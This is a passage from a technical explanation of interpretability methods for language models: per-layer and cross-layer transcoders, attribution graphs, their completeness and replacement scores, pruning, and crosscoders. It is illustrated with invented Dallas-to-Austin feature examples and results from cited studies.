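*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the difficulty. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature is sometimes inactive when the Polish-surname feature is active. Averaging over many inputs gives the connection's typical strength, but not its strength on the particular input we wanted to explain.

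### How transcoders bridge the MLP

A per-layer transcoder removes the MLP's neurons from the path between features. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but it trains on a different target. For an MLP input $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z_i$ are its feature activations.

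Now take feature $i$ in an early transcoder and feature $j$ in a later one. When feature $i$ is active, it adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation $z_i$. The stream carries that vector forward unchanged, and feature $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction $e_j$. Leaving normalization aside, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ on the same token is

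$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and the dot product is 0.3, it contributes 1.2 to "Texas". The dot product stays 0.3 on every input. Feature $j$'s own nonlinearity determines whether it becomes active, but this nonlinearity now belongs to a node of the graph and no longer distorts the edges.

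Contributions between tokens go through attention. For an attention head that moves information from token $s$ to token $t$, the contribution to feature $j$ is

$$\alpha_{s \to t}\; \big(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, x_s\big)$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$, $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed matrix for extracting and writing information, and $\alpha_{s \to t}$ is the attention weight. The attention weight depends on the input, but once we know it, everything else is a fixed matrix applied to a vector.

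Dunefsky and colleagues use these formulas to search backward from one feature. They find the earlier features and heads that contributed most to it, then repeat the search from each of those, keeping only the strongest contributors at every step. The resulting paths form a circuit.

The fixed part can be useful without running the model on any text. Multiplying a feature's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

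This is useful partly because transcoder features seem no harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features of each kind from Pythia 410M without knowing which was which, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

Two features can have a large fixed weight between them and never be active on the same text, so a large weight doesn't mean that the model uses the connection. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference and checked for it in an 18-layer model, using cross-layer transcoders. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

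Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, also found that strong weights do not always correspond to links that hold across contexts. Their method uses only weights that stand out sharply, then runs the model on the suggested tokens to check that the feature becomes active. The fixed weights are best treated as a list of possible connections, and finding which of them matter on a prompt requires the activations.

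### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph combines transcoder edges with error terms like those in SAE circuits. Ameisen and colleagues developed the procedure with cross-layer transcoders, but it works the same way with per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

Researchers first run the prompt through the original model and record each MLP's input and output, all the attention weights, and the numbers by which normalization divides each vector. They then replace every MLP with its transcoder.

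The replacement model is usually not accurate enough by itself. Small reconstruction errors at one layer change the input to the next, and they add up. Even with their largest dictionary, Ameisen and colleagues' replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of their test cases. (They left out tokens that the original found easy to predict.)

To study one prompt, the researcher therefore makes two changes that tie the replacement to the recorded run:

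- **Freezing.** Attention weights and normalization factors normally depend on the vectors passing through the model. The researcher fixes them at their recorded values, which turns each attention head into a fixed linear map. The graph can then show what information a head moved, but not why it attended to that token.
- **Error nodes.** At every layer and token position, the researcher adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. This difference is a constant vector with no incoming edges, because no feature explains where it came from.

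The result is the local replacement model. On this prompt, all its activations and outputs exactly match those of the original model. They match by construction, so this is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions gets two nodes. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

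$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is called the virtual weight. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the formula this way for PLTs, which they trained on a version of Google's Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text. (With a cross-layer transcoder, the weight is a sum over all the layers to which the source writes before the target reads.)

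The matrix $J$ describes how a vector added at the source's position reaches the target's position. It sums over all routes between them that use only the residual stream and frozen attention heads. If both features are on the same token and no attention head is involved, $J$ only rescales for normalization, and the virtual weight is essentially the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$ again. Routes through another transcoder feature don't count toward this edge, because they appear in the graph as two or more edges in a row.

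To find the edges into a target, the program runs one backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target's encoder direction. It then takes the dot product of the result with each source's output vector. This is similar to the gradient method for SAEs, except that the backward pass stops at the MLPs, which transcoder features have replaced. The rest of the path is linear, so the edges are exact for the local replacement model. Checking whether they are also right for the original model requires an experiment on that model.

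Running one backward pass per target is slow when thousands of features are active. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses such graphs to study whether models plan ahead, and limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

### One feature by hand

Since the edges are linear, the input to a feature is just the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the transcoder has one. Here is an invented example for a "Texas" feature at the word "Dallas", with a threshold of 0.5 and no constant:

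| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| "Sports teams" feature | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.9 |

The total of 0.9 is above the threshold, so the feature is active. With a JumpReLU transcoder, its activation is the full 0.9, because the threshold only determines whether the feature is active and is not subtracted from the total. This value becomes the source activation for the feature's outgoing edges.

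An edge measures a source feature's contribution, which can differ from the effect of removing that feature. Without the "Dallas" feature, the total would be −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, so "Texas" would switch off. Its activation would fall by 0.9, although the edge from "Dallas" was 1.2. Removing "sports teams" would raise the activation to 1.5.

Removing the error would leave 0.6, so the features are enough to explain why "Texas" is active. If the threshold were 0.7, the feature would be active only because of something the transcoders had missed, and nobody could trace that part further back.

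### Influence, completeness and replacement

The edges show only direct effects, but "Dallas" may matter mostly through "Texas". Indirect influence measures the effect of one node on another through all the paths between them. The calculation first takes the absolute value of every edge, then divides each by the total entering the same node, so that each node's incoming edges add up to one. In the example, the absolute values add up to 2.1, so "Dallas" gets a share of 0.57, "sports teams" 0.29 and the error node 0.14.

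The influence of a path is the product of its shares. Suppose "Texas" has a share of 0.5 in a "say Austin" feature, which has a share of 0.6 in the output "Austin". The path from "Dallas" through both is worth 0.57 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.17. If "Dallas" also has a direct edge to the output with a share of 0.1, its indirect influence is 0.27. For the whole graph, with $\hat{A}$ as the matrix of shares, the sum over paths of every length is

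$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The series ends because edges only run forward through the layers. Despite its name, $B$ includes direct edges, which are the first term.

Influence is calculated with absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish between promoting an output and suppressing it. Two large contributions that cancel out would both count as influential.

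Two scores use these shares to measure how much of a graph is features and how much is error. One of them, the completeness score, is based on the fraction of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes. For the "Texas" feature above, this fraction is 1.8/2.1, or 0.86. The score is the average of this fraction over all nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

Every path to the output begins at either a token embedding or an error node, since all other nodes have incoming edges. The replacement score is the share of the total influence along whole paths that begins at the embeddings.

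Errors lower the replacement score much more than the completeness score. If each step in a five-step chain from a token to the output gets 90% of its input from the step before and 10% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

Real graphs are more complex than simple chains, but they show a similar gap between completeness and replacement scores. With their best cross-layer transcoder, Zhuo and colleagues report averages of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of a graph built from PLTs that scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement. Nearly two-thirds of the influence on the output in that graph began in error nodes, but a reader who saw only the completeness score would think that features explained most of the graph.

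The replacement score is also more sensitive than completeness to a dictionary that no longer fits the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes an experiment that edited a single fact in a model but kept the transcoders trained on the original. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, and completeness by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts.

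A graph can have a high replacement score and still be hard to understand. A graph made from all of a model's MLP neurons scores 1.0 because it leaves no error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore compares neurons with transcoders at the same L0. With 10 to 100 active units, the *Gemma Scope* transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

A replacement model's predictions can improve without raising its replacement score. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers at several organizations, describes further training a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The predictions improved, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

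(Marks and colleagues also use the word "completeness", but for a different test. They remove the circuit from the model and check how much of the behavior the remaining parts can still produce.)

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make the graph readable, the pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. It then ranks the remaining edges in a similar way and keeps those that account for 98% of their total influence. With these settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically get a graph with a tenth as many nodes and one five-hundredth as many edges.

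The thresholds are a matter of judgment. These are the results for one prompt, in which the model completes an invented acronym:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score falls because the calculation treats the removed nodes as errors. Otherwise a researcher could make any graph look complete by deleting whatever was hard to explain.

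Training a sparser transcoder and pruning more both make the graph smaller. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues got the best results by combining the two. They recommend training transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

A pruned graph still has many features with similar roles, so researchers usually group them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For an acronym, only the word's first letter matters, so they treat the three as one. This grouping matches features by what they do on one prompt, and the same features might belong in separate groups on another. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but found no method that covered every case. *Automated Attribution Graph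 Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later automatic pipeline that typically reduces a graph to 30 to 50 named supernodes. Its average replacement score was 0.69, counting only the features it had grouped.

### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues' review includes a graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" on Gemma 2 2B. "Texas" features become active first and contribute to "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin". Shortcut paths also run from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through any "Texas" feature. The model seems to use both routes at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

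Each of the two routes has its own edges in the graph, so a researcher can compare their contributions. A dictionary alone could not have separated the routes.

A second graph, for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", shows in more detail where the concept appears. The developers of *Circuit Tracer*, an open-source library that also runs on the Neuronpedia website, labeled the graph's features by hand. Their version has a "Texas" supernode, a group of six features at the word "Dallas", in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20 of the model's 26. The layer-20 feature is also active at the final word, "is", where the model produces its answer. Features for capital cities, and for saying the name of one, are active there too, in layers 7 to 21. Someone who looked only at layer 10 would have found none of the "Texas" features, although the graph has them in both earlier and later layers.

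The developers then tested whether the "Texas" features affected the original model's answer. They made a similar graph for a prompt about Oakland and found features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original values. The model's top answer changed from "Austin" (probability 0.441) to "Sacramento" (0.303).

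This is good evidence that Gemma represents the state and uses that representation to choose the capital. It is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on that route, because the changes were far larger than any the model would produce by itself. "Austin" also kept a probability of 0.087 and remained the third most likely answer. The shortcut from "Dallas" may still have been working, or the intervention may have missed some of the model's representation of Texas.

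## What does a layer-by-layer decomposition miss?

The "Texas" group in the Gemma graph has six features in six layers. They could be six separate steps, one concept that later layers keep strengthening, or pieces of a single computation spread over several layers. Per-layer dictionaries can produce much the same result in all three cases, because each learns from only one layer.

### Two layers acting as one

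Layers run one after another, but two neighboring layers can work almost side by side. Take two MLPs, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and leave out attention and normalization. If $h_0$ is the residual stream before the first MLP, the stream after the second is

$$h_2 = h_0 + M_1(h_0) + M_2\big(h_0 + M_1(h_0)\big)$$

The order of the layers matters only because $M_1(h_0)$ appears inside the last term. If $M_2$ barely responds to what $M_1$ has just written, then

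$$h_2 \approx h_0 + M_1(h_0) + M_2(h_0)$$

When the MLPs in two layers read the same input and the residual stream adds their outputs, a single MLP with all their neurons would compute exactly the same thing. In their crosscoder paper, Lindsey and colleagues call such layers "almost parallel branches".

In ordinary superposition, a model represents a concept with a combination of neurons in one layer. If two layers work like one wide layer, the combination can include neurons from both, which is called cross-layer superposition. Training rewards good predictions, and the predictions are often just as good whether the model computes "Texas" in layer 10, in layer 11 or half in each. Splitting a computation across layers is especially natural when the model has more layers than the computation has steps.

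Suppose that at the word "Dallas", the layer-10 MLP writes 3 units along the "Texas" direction and 2 along the "violin" direction, and the layer-11 MLP writes 3 units of "Texas" and −2 of "violin". The violin parts cancel, leaving 6 units of "Texas". A per-layer transcoder (PLT) for layer 10 would learn a feature that writes a mixture of Texas and violin, and one for layer 11 would learn Texas minus violin. Both would describe their own layer correctly, but neither would have a clean "Texas" feature. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 11 would do better, because the stream at that point contains the sum of both layers' outputs. An SAE after layer 10 would have only that layer's contribution, which still includes the violin part.

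There is some evidence that layers in real models are close to parallel. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) ran neighboring layers of Meta's Llama 2 7B in pairs, so that the second layer in each pair no longer received the output of the first. Pairing layers 4 to 29 reduced the model's depth from 32 to 19 and raised its perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 (lower perplexity means better text prediction). Shuffling layers 15 to 25 also raised it to 9.1. Removing a layer did more harm than running two in parallel, so the layers were doing useful work even though their exact order mattered less.

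This doesn't show that any particular concept is split between layers. Perplexity also rose by almost half, so the second layers had been using some of what the first ones wrote. Order mattered much more in the early layers and the last two. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks do, so the multi-step computations that researchers most want to trace may be among the least parallel.

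Theory offers little help so far. There are mathematical limits on how many features a layer of a given width can hold in superposition, but in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found no published limit for features spread across several layers.

### The same feature at every layer

A concept can also appear in many layers' dictionaries even when those layers don't compute it jointly. Once a layer has written "Texas" to the residual stream, the concept stays there, so every later SAE has to reconstruct it and may learn its own feature for it.

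Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the cost with a hypothetical circuit in which two features persist through five layers and the model computes a third from them. With concepts from the Dallas prompt filled in, it looks like this:

| Residual stream after layer | "Texas" | "Capital" | "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | present | present | – |
| 11 | present | present | – |
| 12 | present | present | present |
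| 13 | present | present | present |
| 14 | present | present | present |

The MLPs in layers 12 and 13 both help compute "Austin", and all three features ("Texas", "capital" and "Austin") are still present after layer 14. Per-layer SAEs need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this. The causal graph has 14 arrows, ten of which only connect a feature to its copy in the next layer. The other four show "Texas" and "capital" each contributing to "Austin" at two layers. An ideal description would have three features and two arrows.

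Real SAEs do learn such copies. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the automatic labels of matched features in layers 5 and 6. Pairs with very similar directions had an average label similarity of 0.682, compared with 0.157 for pairs with little similarity in direction. Most of the closely matched features responded to a single name, such as "Cruz", "Matt" or "Scott". Names are among the simplest concepts a model can carry forward, so the result may not extend to more abstract ones.

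One way to reduce the copying is to train each SAE only on what the previous one could not have predicted. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit a linear map $A$ and a constant $c$ that predict the vector at a later layer $y$ from the vector at an earlier layer $x$. The later SAE then learns to rebuild only the remainder:

$$r_y = h_y - (A h_x + c)$$

They tested this on four layers of Pythia 1.4B. The largest improvement came with 80 active features per layer, where the average similarity between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbor was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. The new SAEs rebuilt less of the variance. But the model predicted text better with their reconstructions than with those of ordinary SAEs when all four layers were replaced and each reconstruction was computed from the original model's vector. When errors could build up from layer to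 layer, ordinary SAEs did better with few active features, and the new ones did better with 160 or more.

The linear map can predict some of a layer's new computation as well as the information carried forward from earlier layers. For example, it can predict the result when a layer doubles every "Texas" signal or adds "Texas" in proportion to "Dallas". The method would then remove this computation along with the copied information.

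### Broken chains

Copies also make a graph fragile. Suppose the "Texas" feature at layer 6 gets most of its input from the one at layer 5, which gets most of its input from the one at layer 4. If the layer-5 transcoder has no "Texas" feature, the MLP still writes the signal, but the graph assigns it to an error node. The signal can't be traced back any further, even if the transcoders for layers 1 to 4 are perfect. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking. It differs from a matching error, where both features exist but a researcher pairs one with the wrong feature.

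The break is often partial, because the residual stream also carries earlier contributions directly to layer 6. Say the layer-6 feature gets 70% of its input from layer 5 and 30% from earlier "Texas" features. If the layer-5 feature is missing, the graph leaves the 70% unexplained. It still shows a weak link to the earlier features, so a reader could wrongly conclude that those features matter little.

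A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces this risk. Its feature at layer 1 can write directly to the outputs of later MLPs, so there are fewer links to lose. It can still miss a concept entirely. Ameisen and colleagues used a CLT to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a malware request with some words scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in their joint review that error nodes often prevent them from tracing the important circuits.

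### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which their 18-layer model should complete with "Denmark". The PLT graph contains a path of length seven in which each Copenhagen feature activates the next. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replace them all, so the paths are shorter and the graph is much easier to read.

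A PLT predicts only what one MLP adds, so the Copenhagen features are not copies of the kind that SAEs produce. If the PLTs are accurate, successive MLPs each added information about Copenhagen.

A plausible reason for this repetition is that later layers have to write "Copenhagen" again to keep it readable. In many models the residual stream grows roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner observed this in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and Ameisen and colleagues found the same in their 18-layer model. Normalization divides the stream by its overall size before each layer reads it, so an old contribution has less and less effect. If the stream grows by 5% per layer, a contribution that no layer renews shrinks to 38% of its original relative size after 20 layers.

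The PLT graph also contains a more complicated pattern, in which some of the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. This influence only runs forward through the layers, so a Copenhagen feature at one layer activates a Denmark feature at a later one, which activates another Copenhagen feature at a still later layer.

The CLT graph shows none of this. It attributes what later MLPs write about Copenhagen to a Copenhagen feature at layer 1, even if those MLPs were responding to information about Denmark.

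The two graphs therefore predict different results from suppressing the first Denmark feature. The later Copenhagen signals should weaken according to the PLT graph but not the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also has this back-and-forth, the CLT is unfaithful to it. The graphs alone can't show whether the original model does, since both come from replacement models.

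### What per-layer features get right

A per-layer transcoder feature reads from and writes to the same places as one of the model's MLPs. So if seven layers each do part of the computation involving Copenhagen, a graph with seven features describes the model more accurately than a graph with one, even if it looks repetitive.

CLT features are much less closely tied to a layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures the share of each feature's output, by vector length, that goes to layers after the one it reads, using public CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. For features that don't resemble any single neuron, the share was generally above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of features that do match a neuron had a share of around 0.5. A real neuron writes only to the output of its own MLP, so even when a CLT feature reads almost exactly what a neuron reads, about half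 of its output represents what other layers wrote.

Tests on the original model also suggest that PLTs are good at describing single steps. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a feature and compared how the replacement model and the original responded. One layer later, the PLT had a smaller error than the CLT. Over several layers, errors built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs than in the CLTs. Both predicted the direction of the change about equally well.

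CLTs usually do better for whole graphs. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, though PLTs were "not dramatically worse". They leave open why cross-layer connections help and what the connections correspond to in the original model. One hypothesis is that each MLP is partly linear and the connections capture earlier features passing through it. If so, adding a linear connection to each PLT should bring much of the same benefit, but on GPT-2 it did not.

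### Persistence, amplification or joint computation

Suppose "Texas" has a strength of 6 in the residual stream after layer 11. An SAE at that point can't tell how it got there. To find out, an experimenter can measure how much each MLP wrote along the "Texas" direction, then subtract layer 10's contribution from the stream, let layer 11 run again and see what it writes this time. In the simplest cases, the results would be:

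| | Layer 10 writes | Layer 11 writes | Layer 11 writes after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive persistence | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplification | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Joint computation | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first measurement identifies passive persistence, but distinguishing amplification from joint computation requires an intervention. A concept that grows gradually over several layers is therefore weak evidence for cross-layer superposition. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, one layer could have produced the feature in full and the next could have amplified it. Calvo González and colleagues use a version of the same intervention when they run layers in parallel, but this removes everything the first layer wrote from the second layer's input, so it can't show which concepts depended on the order of the layers.

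Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLPs relay many features essentially unchanged but along a new direction. An experimenter who measured only the old direction could wrongly conclude that a feature had persisted without any MLP acting on it.

The usual way of intervening on CLT features is also unsuitable for this test. Suppose a CLT feature writes to the outputs of layers 10 and 11. If layer 11's part is a response to layer 10's, adding both parts while the model runs counts that response twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a range of layers. But if layer 11 is inside that range, it can't respond to the change at layer 10, and the test needs that response to distinguish amplification from joint computation.

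Real results may not match any row of the table exactly. If layer 11's contribution dropped from 3 to 1.5, it would probably be partly amplifying layer 10's signal and partly computing "Texas" independently. If its contribution rose to 4, layer 11 would be compensating for the missing signal, and the experiment would understate how much layer 10 normally contributes.

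## How does a crosscoder represent one concept at many layers?

A crosscoder's features span layers, so researchers don't have to match up features from different layers afterward, and the description of the model is much shorter. But training doesn't guarantee that a feature draws on all the layers it describes, and a recent test suggests that a typical feature depends mostly on one or two of them.

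### One activation, several directions

In the basic version, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, the encoder reads the residual stream at every layer in a set $L$ and adds up the results. The decoder then rebuilds every layer from the same list of activations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell \in L} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

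Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but all the layers share $z$, so it has no layer index.

Suppose a crosscoder covers layers 9 to 11, and its "Texas" feature has an encoder bias of −1. At the word "Dallas", the numbers might be:

| | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the encoder's sum | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
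| Length of the decoder direction | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Amount of "Texas" written | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The contributions add up to 4, the bias brings the total down to 3, and the decoder multiplies each direction by 3.

The three directions can point different ways, but training fixes their lengths, so whenever this feature is active, it is 1.2 times as strong at layer 11 as at layer 10. Suppose the model recognizes Texas by layer 10 when a prompt mentions Dallas, but only at layer 11 when the prompt mentions the Alamo. A single feature can't describe both cases accurately, so the crosscoder would either need two "Texas" features or reconstruct layer 10 inaccurately on some prompts.

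### The price of an extra layer

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and a sparsity penalty. With $d_i^\ell$ as the direction of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell \in L} \lVert h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell \in L} \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert$$

Later layers tend to have longer vectors, which would dominate the first term, so Lindsey and colleagues normalize each layer separately before training.

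The penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the summed lengths of its directions. An alternative is to join the directions end to end into one long vector and use the length of that, which replaces the inner sum with a joint norm:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\ell \in L} \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert^2}$$

The joint norm penalizes features that span many layers less than the summed penalty does. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 at each of 18 layers. The summed penalty is 18 times its activation, the same as the total for 18 separate SAE features that each have that activation. The joint penalty is $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, times its activation. A crosscoder with the joint penalty could therefore reach a lower loss than a set of SAEs just because its penalty is smaller. Lindsey and colleagues used the summed penalty in all their experiments, which keeps the losses comparable.

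The two penalties also treat weak directions differently. If a feature's direction has length 1 at layer 10, adding a direction of length 0.1 at layer 11 raises the summed penalty by 0.1 but the joint penalty by only about 0.005. The joint penalty therefore does little to shrink small directions at extra layers. The summed penalty rises at the same rate with the length of every direction, which pushes weak ones toward zero and leaves some features with a direction at only one layer.

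*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows this effect in crosscoders for layers 12 and 16 of Pythia 1.4B. With the summed penalty at its weakest setting, about 7% of features wrote almost entirely to layer 12 and 21% almost entirely to layer 16. With the joint penalty there were no such features. There were also none with TopK, which puts no price on the length of a feature's directions. (At that setting the penalized crosscoders were hardly sparse, with more than 2,700 features active on a token.)

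Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report the same contrast in crosscoders that compare two models. They also point out that the summed penalty doesn't disadvantage shared features. A feature that both models share incurs twice the penalty, but it also reduces the error in both. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training favors those that reduce error in both models. An exclusive feature then has to cover more cases to be learned, which makes it more polysemantic. The same reasoning should apply to layers, so features exclusive to one layer may be harder to interpret than shared ones.

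Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the joint norm may be the better choice for researchers who don't need layer-specific features or a fair comparison with SAEs. It gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model.

### Which layers a feature may read

The basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning that a feature can use information from later layers to describe earlier ones. If the encoder in the example detected Texas strongly at layer 11 and not at all at layer 9, the decoder would still add a Texas component to its reconstruction of layer 9. This may be acceptable for summarizing what the model contains, but not for explaining cause and effect within it.

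Other variants restrict what each feature reads and predicts:

| Variant | Each feature reads | Each feature predicts | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the layers | The same layers | Finding concepts that span layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and later ones | Circuits, including attention outputs |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only what the model computes from that point on | Circuits through the MLPs |

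Lindsey and colleagues found both causal variants helpful for simplifying circuits. Each feature in a circuit needs a definite starting point, so that a researcher can ask which earlier features activated it. An acausal feature has none, because its activation is a sum over all the layers.

A weakly causal crosscoder can also shorten the circuit. Suppose a "Texas" feature reads at layer 1 and writes to layer 10, where it provides most of the input to another feature. The graph can then link the two features directly, without the copies of the "Texas" feature that per-layer SAEs would put in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this shorter causal path probably differs from what happens in the original model, where the layers in between may have done some of the computation.

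The cross-layer transcoder is a strictly causal variant of the crosscoder. Like other transcoders, it does not model attention. Lindsey and colleagues considered several ways to address this, including using weakly causal crosscoders for the attention outputs, designing an interpretable replacement for attention, and freezing the attention patterns for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues later froze the attention patterns in their attribution graphs.

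An acausal crosscoder also leaves open how the model gets from one layer to the next. To measure the gap, a researcher can take the crosscoder's reconstruction of one layer, run the model's real next layer on it, and compare the result with the crosscoder's own reconstruction of that next layer:

$$\lVert f^{\ell}(\hat{h}_{\ell-1}) - \hat{h}_{\ell} \rVert$$

where $f^\ell$ is the real layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this error in an attempt to turn crosscoders into mathematical proofs about a model's performance. Some of the error comes from several features acting on the same MLP neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron made up on average only 30% of the total input from all features, counted by absolute size. Keeping only that feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved 10% of the performance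 that the full reconstruction had recovered.

Penalizing these interactions during training raised the figure to 63%, but the errors were still too large to prove anything useful about the whole model. A list of active crosscoder features leaves much of the computation between layers unexplained, even when the features are easy to interpret.

### Eighteen layers with one dictionary

In the experiment behind the original case for crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one for each layer. For both methods, they varied the number of features and the training length to find the best combination at each compute budget.

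The crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the per-layer SAEs with the same total number of features, which suggests that the layers have a lot in common. The crosscoder needs only one feature for "Texas", instead of a copy at every layer as in the SAEs, so it can use the remaining features for other concepts.

The crosscoder took more compute to train, though, because each of its features has an encoder and a decoder direction at every layer. Training one feature takes about 18 times as much compute as training an SAE feature. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. If both had trained for the same number of steps, the crosscoder would have needed about one-ninth as many features as the SAEs to reach that loss.

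The advantage was much larger when Lindsey and colleagues measured sparsity over the whole model, where the crosscoder needed far fewer active features for the same reconstruction error. L0 for the whole model counts a crosscoder feature once, however many layers it spans, but counts a "Texas" feature 18 times if one is active in each of the 18 SAEs. The loss, by contrast, penalizes a feature for every layer it writes to, so it reflects how many features it takes to describe each layer.

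Counting features this way somewhat understates the crosscoder's complexity, because a feature with 18 directions is more complicated than a feature with one. Someone who wants to know how the model represents Texas at layer 12 still has to examine that layer's direction. But for someone reading a list of the concepts active on a token, one entry for Texas is clearly better than 18.

Researchers could get the same short list by clustering SAE features after training, but Lindsey and colleagues expected this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random. Crosscoders build the clustering into training, but they don't remove the randomness. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, about 73% of the features in a standard crosscoder for layers 12 and 16 reappeared with a different random seed. Of the 50 features that mattered most for reconstruction, only about 3% reappeared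 with three of the five training methods, compared with about 93% with the other two.

### Cheaper versions

If most concepts appear in only a few layers, a crosscoder should not need to connect every feature to every layer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by giving each feature a window of $K$ neighboring layers. With $K = 1$, the method amounts to a set of SAEs, and with $K = 18$ it is the full crosscoder.

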